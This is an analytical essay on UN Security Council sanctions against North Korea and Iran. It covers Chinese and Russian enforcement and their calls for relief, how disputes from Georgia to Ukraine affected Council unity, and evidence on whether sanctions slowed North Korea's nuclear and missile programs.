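The losses of 2017 followed more directly from the Council's decisions. China's recorded trade with North Korea fell by more than half in 2018. That was a small loss for an economy of China's size, but China also took some risk of destabilizing North Korea, which it limited by continuing to supply crude oil. Russia lost less trade and bargained for an extra year before North Korean workers had to leave.

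These losses show that Beijing and Moscow meant to enforce at least some of the sanctions. But neither government accepted a loss that threatened its most important aims, and some of the largest concessions in 2010 came more from American pressure than from any sense of duty to the UN.

### The case for easing sanctions

China and Russia have proposed sanctions relief for North Korea since 2019, and in 2026 they argued for it while North Korea was still expanding its weapons programs. At a Security Council meeting on 30 April, Russia's ambassador called North Korea a "close neighbor and partner" and said military cooperation would grow. China's ambassador argued that the resolutions contain "reversibility clauses" that allow the Council to adjust the sanctions, according to an editorial in the South Korean newspaper The Dong-A Ilbo. On 24 September, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei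 Rudenko, called for a review of sanctions he described as open-ended and inhumane, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported.

China is right that the Council can ease the sanctions. Resolution 2397 lets the Council strengthen, modify, suspend or lift them in light of North Korea's compliance. But North Korea has not complied, so the clause gives little support for unconditional relief. It would better support a trade in which North Korea took a limited step and the Council eased some measures in return. China can argue that the Council should have made such a trade in 2018, when North Korea paused its tests and got no UN sanctions relief.

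The Council could also address Russia's complaint about open-ended sanctions by setting "benchmarks", which spell out the progress a target must make before the Council eases its measures. Ungar reported that five of the fourteen UN sanctions regimes had them. Benchmarks would give North Korea a clearer way out without letting one permanent member end the sanctions by refusing to renew them.

Both governments would also benefit in practice from easing the sanctions, because it would make some of their existing dealings with North Korea lawful. The United States has wavered too, which has strengthened their political position. The Dong-A Ilbo, which wants the sanctions kept, complained that the American president had called North Korea a "nuclear state" and raised the possibility of easing sanctions.

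### Xi and Kim in 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Pyongyang in June 2026, and Kim Jong Un went to Beijing in December for the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. At their talks on 1 December, Xi called for more cross-border infrastructure, easier movement of people and goods, and steady growth in trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi Holds Talks with Kim* (2026). He also said China was determined to "maintain a favorable strategic environment" for both countries.

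Seiler (2026) points out in *Kim Jong-un's State Visit* that neither China nor North Korea mentioned the nuclear program in its account of the talks. The omission suggests that China was unwilling to risk goodwill by pressing for denuclearization when Kim had Russia as a second patron, though it does not prove that China has abandoned the aim. While Kim was in Beijing, his first vice premier flew to Russia.

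China did not offer to relax the sanctions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim's Beijing visit was a balancing act between China and Russia* quotes Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, who thought North Korea had not got as much cooperation as it wanted. He took China's cautious wording on trade as a sign that it did not intend to undermine the sanctions.

Chung Eun-yi, a South Korean researcher, took a less generous view. Chinese officials have told her for years that China observes the sanctions because it is a responsible major power, but she thinks they are "only opening the back door". That arrangement lets China support North Korea's economy without openly renouncing resolutions it voted for, and Xi was due to meet President Trump in Miami two weeks after the visit. It also limits what Kim can get, since large joint projects, including tourism, would remain difficult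 without sanctions relief, Chung said in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

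## How disputes over other matters affected the sanctions

China and Russia changed their aims slowly, even though their relations with the United States swung sharply. Russia stayed in the Iran talks after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and did not veto sanctions on North Korea in 2017, so unity on the two nuclear programs did not simply follow those relations. Disputes over other matters often delayed or weakened the Council's actions, but the clearest break came when Russia needed North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

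An unrelated dispute can affect sanctions in several ways. One government may win another's vote with a concession elsewhere (a side payment), or withhold its own vote to punish a rival (retaliation). A government may stop trusting the other side to stick to the sanctions' agreed purpose (lost trust). Events may also change what a government needs from the sanctioned country, or how urgent that country's weapons seem (changed need).

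| Episode | State of relations | What was asked | What was agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia war, 2008 | US and Russia in open dispute | Fourth round of Iran sanctions | Resolution 1835, with no sanctions |
| "Reset", 2010 | US and Russia improving ties | Tough Iran sanctions | Resolution 1929, after dilution |
| Libya, 2011–2013 | Russia and China distrust Western use of Council mandates | More pressure on both targets | Two resolutions on North Korea, none on Iran |
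| Crimea, 2014–2015 | US and EU sanction Russia | Unity in the Iran talks | JCPOA and resolution 2231 |
| THAAD, 2016 | US and China at odds over missile defense | Condemnation of North Korean launches, then sanctions | One statement blocked, a later one agreed; resolution 2321 |
| Missile crisis, 2017 | US-Russian ties poor, THAAD dispute continuing | Near-embargo on North Korea | Resolutions 2371, 2375 and 2397 |
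| Tariffs and summits, 2018–2019 | US-China trade war, US-North Korean thaw | Continued enforcement | No new sanctions resolution; proposals for relief |
| Ukraine, 2022–2024 | US and Russia in their worst dispute since the Cold War | Lower oil caps, then renewal of the panel | Two vetoed drafts |
| Attacks on Iran, 2025–2026 | Powers divided over the use of force | Return of UN sanctions and monitoring | Snapback, which Russia and China reject |

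### Georgia and the reset

Russia fought a short war with Georgia in August 2008, while six powers (the permanent members and Germany) were discussing further sanctions on Iran. Security Council Report's *September 2008 Monthly Forecast* (2008) predicted that the war would slow those talks. At a meeting in Washington on 19 September, Russia opposed drafting further measures at that stage, according to a Russian statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Press Release Regarding P5+1 Meeting on Iran in Washington* (2008).

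The following week Russia pulled out of a meeting of the six foreign ministers. Its spokesman said he saw no "fire alarm" over Iran and complained that Washington wanted to punish Russia while asking for its help. The Moscow Times' *Iran Talks Scrapped After Russia Pulls Out* adds that Germany's foreign minister had heard Russia withdrew because the United States had refused to hold a G8 meeting that would have included Russia. Washington denied that any such meeting was scheduled.

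Some cooperation continued. VOA reported that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and her Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, met and agreed to keep working on both Iran and North Korea. On 27 September, in a five-minute meeting, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1835, which restates earlier demands and calls on Iran to comply (United Nations, *Security Council Reaffirms Earlier Resolutions on Iran’s Uranium Enrichment*, 2008). The Washington Times (2008) reported that the sponsors left out new sanctions in deference to Russia and wanted mainly to show Iran that the six powers were still united.

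Some of this restraint might have come even without the war. Russia's UN ambassador said Iran needed time to study an offer the six powers had made in June, and Indonesia told the Council that it would not have supported new sanctions. But Pikayev, a Russian arms control expert, judged in *Why Russia Supported Sanctions Against Iran* (2010) that Moscow had effectively decided to block further sanctions because of the American reaction to the war. The Council had adopted its first three rounds of Iran sanctions within fifteen months, but the fourth came twenty-seven months after the third. Pikayev also attributed this gap to the change of American administration, and President Barack Obama spent much of 2009 seeking talks with Iran.

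The United States retaliated too, withdrawing a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia from congressional consideration in September 2008 over Georgia. It had sent the agreement to Congress in May, a few days after Vladimir Putin signed a decree applying UN sanctions on Iran. Russia's nuclear industry wanted the agreement because it would have allowed Russia to import US-origin spent fuel from countries such as South Korea, so by withdrawing it Washington also gave up a way to reward Russia for its help on Iran.

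Obama revived the agreement in May 2010 as part of his "reset" of relations with Russia. His administration also lifted sanctions on several Russian organizations. It had already dropped plans for a missile defense site in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, both of which Moscow opposed. Russia then voted for resolution 1929 in June.

The American concessions don't fully explain Russia's vote. A Carnegie Endowment (2010) commentary argued that Russia was behaving as it had under President George W. Bush, before any reset. Russia had voted for three rounds of sanctions in those years. Some of the concessions were also small. The penalties on Rosoboronexport, Russia's arms export agency, would have expired that October anyway unless Washington renewed them, according to *State Department Lifts Sanctions Against Russian Entities*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump.

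Russia also had its own grievances against Iran. In 2009 it learned that Iran had been hiding a second enrichment site near Qum, and Iran had rejected Russian offers to supply enriched fuel. Trade between the two countries was worth little more than $3 billion a year, about a tenth of Russia's trade with Turkey. Two days after the vote, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group led by China and Russia, approved a rule that barred countries under UN sanctions from joining. Iran was the only candidate it affected. The United States hadn't needed Russia to do this, which suggests that Russia was annoyed with Iran as well as pleased with Obama. The reset probably made the vote easier and earlier, and Iran's own conduct was much of the reason for it.

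### Libya and the fear of regime change

In March 2011 China and Russia abstained on resolution 1973, which authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and China and Russia accused the West of using a limited mandate to pursue regime change. The Council has not authorized a comparable campaign against a government since.

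Libya's effect on nuclear sanctions is harder to find. China and Russia voted for two more resolutions against North Korea in early 2013, but supported no new ones against Iran. Libya gave them a new example of the danger of permitting force, but they had insisted since 2006 that these resolutions not permit it. In June 2010, nine months before the Libya vote, Russia listed a ban on authorizing force among its conditions for supporting resolution 1929, Pikayev noted.

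American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks probably did as much to end Russian support for more UN measures. The March 2014 Brookings commentary *Three Reasons Why Russia Won’t Wreck the Iran Nuclear Negotiations* says Russian officials worried that these harsh sanctions were meant to bring down the Iranian government. Western governments had used resolution 1929 as a basis for the sanctions, so Russia had reason to expect them to use any new UN resolution the same way.

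### Why the Iran talks survived Crimea

The strongest evidence against a simple link between rivalry and disunity comes from 2014. Russia annexed Crimea in March, during the Iran talks, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's negotiator on Iran, said Crimea mattered incomparably more than Iran and threatened to retaliate in the talks if the West forced Russia to. But in the same interview, Interfax's *Russia against "higher ante" in Iran negotiations because of Ukraine events* (2014), he said Russia had a "fundamental, deep, and very well-defined interest" in the negotiations.

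Brookings predicted that Russia would put its interest in the nuclear talks first. Russia did not want an Iranian bomb, and the talks gave it standing as a global power. If they failed, the United States or Israel might bomb Iran without asking the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia also had little business in Iran to protect, and it benefited from the oil sanctions, which had halved a competitor's exports. Russia and Iran were discussing a barter deal for up to 500,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day, which could have severely weakened the Western sanctions, but Brookings thought the two countries' mistrust would limit such schemes.

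The United States and Russia kept working together on Iran despite their dispute over Ukraine. In a phone call in June 2015, Obama told Putin to remove Russian troops and equipment from Ukraine and stressed the need for unity on Iran, according to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of the President's Call with President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2015). The six powers and Iran reached their deal three weeks later. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama and Putin*, Obama said that Russia had "compartmentalized" in a way that surprised him, and that there would have been no deal without its help.

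Keeping Iran separate from Ukraine also helped Russia in the dispute over Ukraine. Frolov (2015), in *Why Obama and Putin Are Tied to Each Other*, argued that the Kremlin saw joint work on Iran as proof of its parity with Washington, which could make Ukraine look like a minor disagreement. But Russia had not become more helpful on Syria or the Balkans, according to a commentary published weeks after the Iran deal on the site of PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars.

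This case is limited evidence about new sanctions, because the West was asking Russia to help finish an agreement that would lift sanctions, and Russia already disliked them. In 2008 the West had asked Russia to support more sanctions. Russia did stand to lose from a deal in 2015, since it would bring Iranian oil back to the market, but it did not have to increase pressure on Iran, its partner, while under pressure itself.

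### From THAAD to the missile crisis

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, in South Korea. China feared that the system's radar could also watch Chinese missiles. When a North Korean missile landed near Japan in August, China asked the UN Security Council to add a line against new missile defenses to its statement of condemnation. Because the statement needed consensus, the Council issued nothing, according to Inquirer's *China thwarts UN condemnation of North Korea missile launch*. Later that month the Council condemned further launches in a statement that left out China's line, MaltaToday's *UN condemns North Korea for ballistic missile tests* reported.

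China did not block sanctions over THAAD. After the fifth nuclear test that September, the United States and China negotiated for nearly three months, and the main problem seems to have been coal. 38 North's *Recycling the Playbook* (2016) reports that China had not reduced its coal imports since March and bought a record amount in August, relying on the livelihood exception. The record month came just after the THAAD decision, but the lax enforcement had begun four months before the decision. Britain's ambassador said the coal cap they agreed on would cost North Korea a quarter of its foreign income. China and Russia voted for the sanctions, then criticized the missile defense plan in their Council statements, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016).

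By mid-2017 THAAD was operating, and China was punishing South Korean businesses for it. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also dismal. Putin ordered deep cuts to American diplomatic staff, and days later, on 2 August, President Donald Trump signed a law that tightened sanctions on Russia. Still, on 5 August Russia and China both voted for the full ban on North Korean coal. When a North Korean missile flew over Japan at the end of the month, the Council condemned it within a day (United Nations, 2017).

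In April, Trump had said China would get a better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem. That may have helped with China, but Russia received no such offer, and its relations with Washington were getting worse. Both governments, however, were alarmed that North Korea was testing missiles that could reach the United States and that Trump was threatening war. Sanctions were a way to keep the matter in the Security Council.

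### Tariffs and summits

That alarm faded in 2018, when North Korea suspended its nuclear and long-range missile tests and Trump met Kim Jong Un in June. The next month the United States put its first large round of tariffs on Chinese goods. In August Trump cancelled his secretary of state's trip to Pyongyang and complained that China was helping less because of his tougher stance on trade (Finnegan 2018, *Trump asks Pompeo not to go to North Korea*). He said the trip would probably have to wait until he had settled the trade dispute (Lincoln Daily News, *Trump cancels Pompeo's trip to North*). China's foreign ministry expressed "serious concern" at his remarks.

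The thaw that Trump himself had started with North Korea is an alternative to the explanation he gave. In 2020, FDD argued that Moscow and Beijing had exploited the thaw to ease off while Washington was presenting its outreach to Kim as a success. By then the Trump administration was also declining to add new sanctions of its own. FDD cited a count by the Institute for Science and International Security in which the number of countries involved in violations rose from 49 in 2017 to 62 in 2020.

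The thaw is a better explanation than the trade war. Russia had no trade war with the United States, yet it joined China in proposing sanctions relief in December 2019. China's customs records also continued to show almost no trade in banned goods while the tariffs were rising, so Beijing did not retaliate by openly resuming that trade. The tariffs may still have made it less willing to chase smugglers, but that would be much harder to detect.

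### Ukraine and the attacks on Iran

In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia and China vetoed lower caps on North Korea's oil imports. The invasion can't fully explain the split, because the Council had been deadlocked since 2019 and China was not fighting in Ukraine. China also had its own disputes with the United States, which announced the vote the day after President Joe Biden finished a tour of Asia to reinforce American alliances, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea*.

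The war in Ukraine changed how Russia treated other UN sanctions. Ungar reports that in 2023 Russia privately threatened to veto the renewal of sanctions on the Somali militant group Al-Shabaab over a brief mention of Eritrea. The same wording had appeared every year since 2009, but Eritrea had started voting with Russia on Ukraine. In August 2023 Russia ended the sanctions on Mali, where UN monitors had reported on abuses linked to Wagner mercenaries. Lopez, the former panel member who spoke to USIP, thinks Western sanctions also hardened Moscow's view that UN sanctions were a cover for Western control of trade and finance.

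China and Russia supported a new sanctions regime on Haiti's gangs in October 2022, and both generally back sanctions on jihadist groups. In July 2024, four months after Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring the North Korea sanctions, both voted to improve the procedure for removing names from UN sanctions lists. If they had been refusing to cooperate with the West in general, they would have blocked these measures too. Russia obstructed sanctions most where they exposed its own conduct or hurt governments that were useful to it.

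The war in Ukraine disrupted the Iran nuclear talks, although Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had not. In March 2022 Russia demanded written guarantees that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran under a revived nuclear deal. The talks paused, and Russia said within days that it had received the guarantees. The parties still failed to revive the deal, partly because of Iran's own demands, so Russia's intervention delayed the talks but probably did not prevent an agreement.

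After the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Russia and China could argue that the attackers had caused the loss of inspections that the E3 then demanded Iran restore. But the split predated the bombing, since Russia and China had voted on 12 June, the day before Israel's first strikes, against an IAEA board resolution that found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Iran was attacked again in 2026, and the two continued to vote against the restored sanctions, as they had in 2025.

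### Changes of course in Washington

American policy also changed for reasons unrelated to either nuclear program or the other powers' actions. The most damaging case was the US exit from the JCPOA in 2018. A smaller one came on 18 November 2026, when the UN General Assembly's human rights committee considered its yearly resolution on abuses in North Korea. The United States demanded a vote, ending ten years of adoption by consensus, and then abstained. The resolution passed by 95 votes to 14, with 58 abstentions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. forces first vote in a decade on North Korea*.

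The American delegate objected to a passage asking the Security Council to consider referring North Korea to the International Criminal Court, and said his government's view of the abuses had not changed. Other American actions support his explanation. The United States had sanctioned the court in October, and on the day of his objection it also abstained on a resolution about Myanmar for the same reason. But it had co-sponsored the North Korea text in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US co-sponsor NK human rights resolution as China, Russia dissent*, and Kim (2026), in *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights*, points out that it had not objected to the court's inclusion then. Trump was also seeking another summit with Kim Jong Un.

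The abstention did not violate any sanctions, since the resolution is not binding and concerns human rights. It matters here because a quarrel with a court in The Hague separated the United States from Japan, South Korea and the Europeans on North Korea, much as a dispute over Georgia had once separated Russia from the other five powers on Iran.

### When a quarrel spread

The state of relations between Russia and the United States alone predicts little about whether Russia will cooperate on sanctions. Russia helped on Iran in 2015 and on North Korea in 2017, although its relations with Washington were worse in those years than in 2008. Trump and Putin held a friendly summit in Alaska in August 2025, but six weeks later Russia was refusing to recognize the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran.

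In the cases where cooperation held, Russia and China wanted something from the joint effort itself, and the target had little to offer them in their quarrel with Washington. In 2014 Russia wanted a negotiated end to the Iran dispute, and Iran could do little to help it in Crimea. In 2017 both powers wanted to prevent a war in Korea. By September 2023 North Korea had shells that Russia needed at the front in Ukraine, so Russia's quarrel with the West gave it a reason to arm North Korea. This pattern fits the nine episodes better than rivalry alone does, but they can't prove it, particularly because the threat from North Korea and relations among the powers often changed together.

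Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which uses statistics and case studies to examine earlier sanctions, found that other states cooperate more when the leading sanctioner accepts real costs itself and when an international institution backs the measures. Institutions also make it easier to trade favors across issues. In her account, Britain could use bargaining over European Community business during the 1982 Falklands war to help keep its partners behind sanctions on Argentina. Linking issues this way can hold a coalition together, as it may have done in 2010. The United States had the Council's backing on North Korea and Iran, but it traded so little with either country that it could not show its commitment by giving up much trade.

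Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) explains why sanctions have gaps even when governments are on good terms. Early, who studied mainly American sanctions, distinguishes commercial sanctions-busting, which is profitable because the target's usual suppliers have left, from aid that a government gives the target for political reasons. Commercial sanctions-busting often runs through countries allied with the sanctioning state. Dubai became a major route for goods to Iran even though the United Arab Emirates is an American partner. China's smugglers fit the commercial pattern, which would help explain why they carried on through both the trade war and the thaw. Russia's arms trade with North Korea fits neither pattern neatly, since Moscow is paying for weapons it needs. If that need drives the trade, an end to the fighting in Ukraine should weaken Russia's reason to shield North Korea, whether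 or not Moscow's relations with Washington improve.

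## Whether sanctions slowed North Korea's nuclear and missile programs

The sanctions cut North Korea's recorded trade by more than half, despite China's lax policing at sea. It is much harder to tell whether they slowed its weapons program, because we can't observe how the program would have progressed without them. North Korea had an intercontinental missile in 2017. Sanctions delayed it by three years if the country could otherwise have had one by 2014, but not at all if it could not have built one before 2017 anyway.

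Comparing the number of sanctions with the number of tests does not show whether sanctions slowed the programs. The Security Council imposed sanctions because North Korea tested weapons, so both numbers would have risen together even if the sanctions had slowed the programs a great deal.

### Tests, missiles and warheads

The table lists each nuclear test with the strongest UN measures already in force that day. The yields are rough because outsiders infer them from seismic waves and have to guess how deep the device was buried. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

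| Nuclear test | Estimated yield, kilotons | UN measures in force |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Oct 2006 | Under 1 | None yet |
| 25 May 2009 | 2–5 | Ban on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods |
| 12 Feb 2013 | 6–16 | Embargo on nearly all arms |
| 6 Jan 2016 | 7–16 | Limits on bulk cash and banking |
| 9 Sept 2016 | 10–25 | Inspection of all cargo, limits on coal exports |
| 3 Sept 2017 | 100–250 | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |

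North Korea passed its main nuclear and missile milestones while the Security Council was still imposing its severe sanctions. Three of the six nuclear tests took place in the twenty months up to September 2017. The last was more powerful than the other five combined and came four weeks after the Council banned all North Korean coal exports. North Korea had tested its first intercontinental missiles in July, before that ban, and it tested another in November, before the Council's deepest cut to its fuel imports. Kim and colleagues calculate that UN bans covered about 20 percent of North Korea's earlier trade after March 2016 and almost 60 percent by the end of 2017.

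Missile development continued afterwards. The next table draws on *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By the usual definitions, short-range missiles fly up to 1,000 kilometres, medium-range ones up to 3,000, intermediate-range ones up to 5,500, and intercontinental ones farther.

| Missile | First displayed | Range class | Design |
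|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-5 | 1984 | Short | One stage, liquid fuel |
| Hwasong-7 | 1993 | Medium | One stage, liquid fuel |
| Hwasong-12 | 2017 | Intermediate | One stage, liquid fuel |
| Hwasong-15 | 2017 | Intercontinental | Two stages, liquid fuel |
| Hwasong-17 | 2020 | Intercontinental | Two stages, liquid fuel |
| Hwasong-18 | 2023 | Intercontinental | Three stages, solid fuel |
| Hwasong-19 | 2024 | Intercontinental | Three stages, solid fuel |

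Solid-fuel missiles are quicker to launch because crews don't have to fuel them first. In 2025 North Korea unveiled the Hwasong-20, the fourth type of intercontinental missile it has shown since the Council last tightened the sanctions. But a missile shown in a parade may not work, and Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear warhead for its intercontinental missiles. They also think none of its submarine-launched missiles are operational.

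By one estimate, North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for at least 90. Probably only a few of the warheads are thermonuclear. SIPRI's estimate a year earlier was 50, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Other estimates are much higher. Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025) reports a think tank's projection that the stockpile could reach 400 by 2040.

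People disagree mainly because nobody outside North Korea knows how much uranium it has enriched. An appendix to the SIPRI chapter gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. That range is so wide that sanctions could have slowed production by a fifth without outsiders being able to detect it.

India and Pakistan offer a rough comparison, though the three countries' economies and aims differ too much for it to show what sanctions did. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and neither has faced UN sanctions like North Korea's. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170, each roughly three times North Korea's number. But the 1998 tests reached at most 12 kilotons, far less than North Korea's most powerful test, and there is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has fielded two-stage thermonuclear weapons.

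### Denying parts

Sanctions could slow the program by denying it parts, cutting its funding, or making the leaders suffer enough to change policy. The Council began with parts, banning the sale of nuclear and missile goods to North Korea in 2006.

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT studied the network of state trading companies that buy both lawful and banned goods for North Korea's government (abstract in Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc*). They discussed the work at a public event (transcript in Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016)). Park interviewed former officials of these companies, a small elite group among some 30,000 defectors (Advisor Perspectives' *How North Korea Evades Sanctions* (2017)).

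The study found that North Korea had grown resistant to sanctions by building up its business operations inside China, according to MIT News's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. North Korean trading companies also hired capable Chinese middlemen. Park called it a "sanction paradox" that the weapons programs improved as sanctions increased (Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016)).

The explanation is probably commercial. Sanctions make a broker's work riskier, so North Korea has to pay more for it, and the higher fees attract more competent brokers. A Chinese company can then order a pump or a machine tool in its own name, and the foreign supplier has little reason to suspect that the order is for North Korea.

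But brokers' fees also reduce what North Korea can buy. If they raised the price of parts by 30 percent, to take an invented figure, a fixed budget would buy 23 percent fewer parts. Park himself accepted that targeted sanctions achieve some of their non-proliferation aims, according to Daily NK's *Financial Sanctions Spurring NK Sophistication*, but he worried that they also give the trading companies a reason to become more sophisticated.

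The interviews are good evidence of how North Korea bought goods but weak evidence of what it failed to buy. An official who arranged shipments might not know that engineers had waited a year for a part or settled for a worse one. The study also predates the sweeping trade bans of 2017.

The freekorea.us blog post *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has* (2014) drew a different lesson from North Korea's skill than Park did. It argued that al-Qaeda, Iran and the Medellín drug cartel also had clever money launderers, and that the US Treasury had been effective against all of them. It attributed North Korea's evasion of sanctions to a shortage of investigators pursuing it. The argument is reasonable for payments in dollars, but less convincing for goods that a Chinese broker buys with yuan.

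### Cutting revenue

From 2016 the Security Council targeted the export income that pays for the weapons. Besides collecting price evidence, Kim and colleagues estimated how much the 2016 and 2017 sanctions damaged North Korean industry, without relying on the government's statistics.

They began with a South Korean institute's list of 2,960 companies that two North Korean state newspapers had mentioned since 2000. They used the location and industry listed for each company to estimate how heavily manufacturing in each of 174 counties depended on products that the Council later banned. They gave more weight to companies that the newspapers mentioned more often, assuming these were larger. Then they compared satellite measurements of each county's brightness in 2013 and 2019. The satellite passes at about 1:30 in the morning, when most street lights outside Pyongyang are off but factories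 with a night shift are lit.

North Korean counties that depended more on banned exports dimmed more. To estimate output from brightness, the researchers used Chinese counties with similar population density and light, where a 1 percent change in brightness went with a 0.42 percent change in output. By that conversion, manufacturing output fell about 4 percent more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to the export bans than in one at the 25th.

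This comparison cannot capture losses that hit every county alike. The researchers therefore built a model in which counties trade with one another and with the outside world, and used it to estimate that the sanctions reduced North Korea's manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and real income by 15.3 percent. South Korea's central bank, using other methods, estimated a similar 16.3 percent fall in manufacturing between 2017 and 2019, but its figure includes every cause of the decline.

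There are several reasons to treat the exact figures with caution:

- Newspaper mentions are a crude measure of a factory's size.
- The effect of the export bans shrinks to about a third once the researchers control for counties' earlier brightness and other characteristics.
- The model fits individual counties poorly. If it predicts that one county will lose 10 percent more output than another, the satellite data show a difference of only about 2 percent on average.

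The estimate for banned imports of machinery and metals matters most for the weapons program but is the weakest. Counties whose industries relied on these goods darkened between 2013 and 2019, but by too little to rule out chance. The effect is larger and clearer if the comparison starts in 2014. These counties had been growing brighter before the sanctions, perhaps because the government was investing in heavy industry, so the later decline could reflect the bans or an end to that investment.

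Even a large loss of national income need not reduce spending on the weapons program. If the program takes 5 percent of an economy that then shrinks by 15 percent, a dictatorship can maintain the program's budget without much trouble, because everyone else's income has to fall by only 15.8 percent instead of 15.

North Korea has a harder time protecting its supply of foreign currency, which it needs to buy foreign parts and cannot print. According to a Cato Institute research brief (2021), its exports fell 91 percent, from $2.9 billion in 2016 to $260 million in 2019. But the brief also notes that rice prices stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the government was still maintaining basic supplies.

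### Raising the leaders' costs

Sanctions might still work if they hurt the people who make the decisions. Yong Suk Lee's *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* is the main study of which parts of North Korea lost most. Lee, then an economist at Stanford, divided the country into squares about a mile across and used satellite images of night lights from 1992 to 2013. He built a sanctions index that rises by one whenever a type of sanction tightens and falls by one whenever a type eases. The index starts at zero in 1992, falls to −10 by 2003, and climbs to 4 by 2010.

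With each additional sanction, the gap in brightness between Pyongyang and the rest of the country widened by 1.9 percent, equivalent to about 0.6 percent in economic output. Over the fourteen sanctions added from 2003 to 2010, the output gap widened by about 8 percent. Manufacturing cities also grew 1 percent brighter relative to the rest of the country with each sanction. The border city of Sinuiju gained more than 10 percent, while traditional ports grew darker.

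Lee concludes that the elite in Pyongyang shielded itself and left the provinces to bear the harm. His results fit the later price data, in which banned imports became more expensive everywhere except the capital. But he measured only the gap between the capital and the provinces, so the capital may also have lost, though by less. His sanctions index also gives a travel restriction the same weight as a trade ban, and the study ends three years before the Council restricted ordinary exports.

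North Korea's own decisions might also have caused both the sanctions and the shift of resources to the capital. To address this, Lee predicted sanctions from the share of US House Foreign Affairs Committee members who belonged to the president's party, which is outside North Korea's control. The results were similar. The method works only if the committee's makeup affected the North Korean economy through sanctions alone, which is plausible but cannot be proved. The abstract of *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* on a Stanford website is worded more cautiously than the paper. It states only that sanctions "may increase" inequality between regions.

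Kim Jong Un did feel some pressure. Lifting the sanctions was reportedly his most important request when he met President Trump in Hanoi in 2019, according to the Cato brief. In January 2021 he admitted to a party congress that his economic plan had failed and blamed "external factors", though he had reason to blame those rather than his own mistakes. The Hanoi meeting ended without an agreement. Sanctions therefore gave the United States something to trade, but Kim would not make the weapons concessions it wanted in return, at least for the relief on offer.

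### Replacing what the sanctions took

North Korea has replaced some lost imports with its own products, but civilian industry has done this poorly. In the model by Kim and colleagues, domestic and foreign goods are weak substitutes. Lee found that as sanctions tightened, North Korea exported fewer capital-intensive goods and imported more of them, the opposite of what successful industrialization would produce. The weapons program has done better, probably because it gets the best engineers and materials first. North Korea also mines its own uranium, so trade bans cannot cut off the raw material for its bombs.

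Theft has replaced much of the lost money. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's second report, *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2025). IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024* puts the 2024 figure at $1.19 billion, about a third of the country's foreign currency earnings that year. The US government later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). North Korean computer workers abroad also bring in money, although their earnings overlap with the wage estimates for all overseas labour.

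| Income | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goods exports | 2016 | $2.9 billion |
| Goods exports | 2019 | $260 million |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | 2024 | $1.19 billion |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | 2025 | Over $2 billion |

The thefts of 2025 were thus worth over two thirds of North Korea's export earnings before the widest bans, and close to its trade deficit that year. Kim and colleagues assumed that North Korea could keep financing a trade deficit. When they ran their model with balanced trade instead, the estimated loss of manufacturing output rose from 12.9 to 22 percent. Stolen money may therefore be sparing North Korea a large part of the damage that the sanctions would otherwise do.

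Theft is a less dependable source of income than coal was. The 2025 total would have been roughly $600 million without the Bybit theft. Hackers also lose some of the value while laundering it, because they pay intermediaries and exchanges freeze some of the funds. The MSMT says the money supports the government's priorities, including its nuclear and missile programs, but there is no public figure for how much of it goes to weapons. The report also has a chapter on hacking aimed at defence companies, which could give North Korean engineers designs they would otherwise have to develop themselves.

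Russian payments for shells, missiles and troops are another substitute, along with any technical help that comes with them. The researcher Olena Guseinova, in studies for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation and South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, estimates that North Korea's arms and troop dealings with Russia are worth billions of dollars. The White House said in December 2022 that the Wagner Group had paid North Korea for rockets and missiles delivered to it the month before. Even those payments came too late to explain how North Korea built its first intercontinental missiles, but Russian money may help explain the growth of its arsenal since.

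### How often UN sanctions succeed

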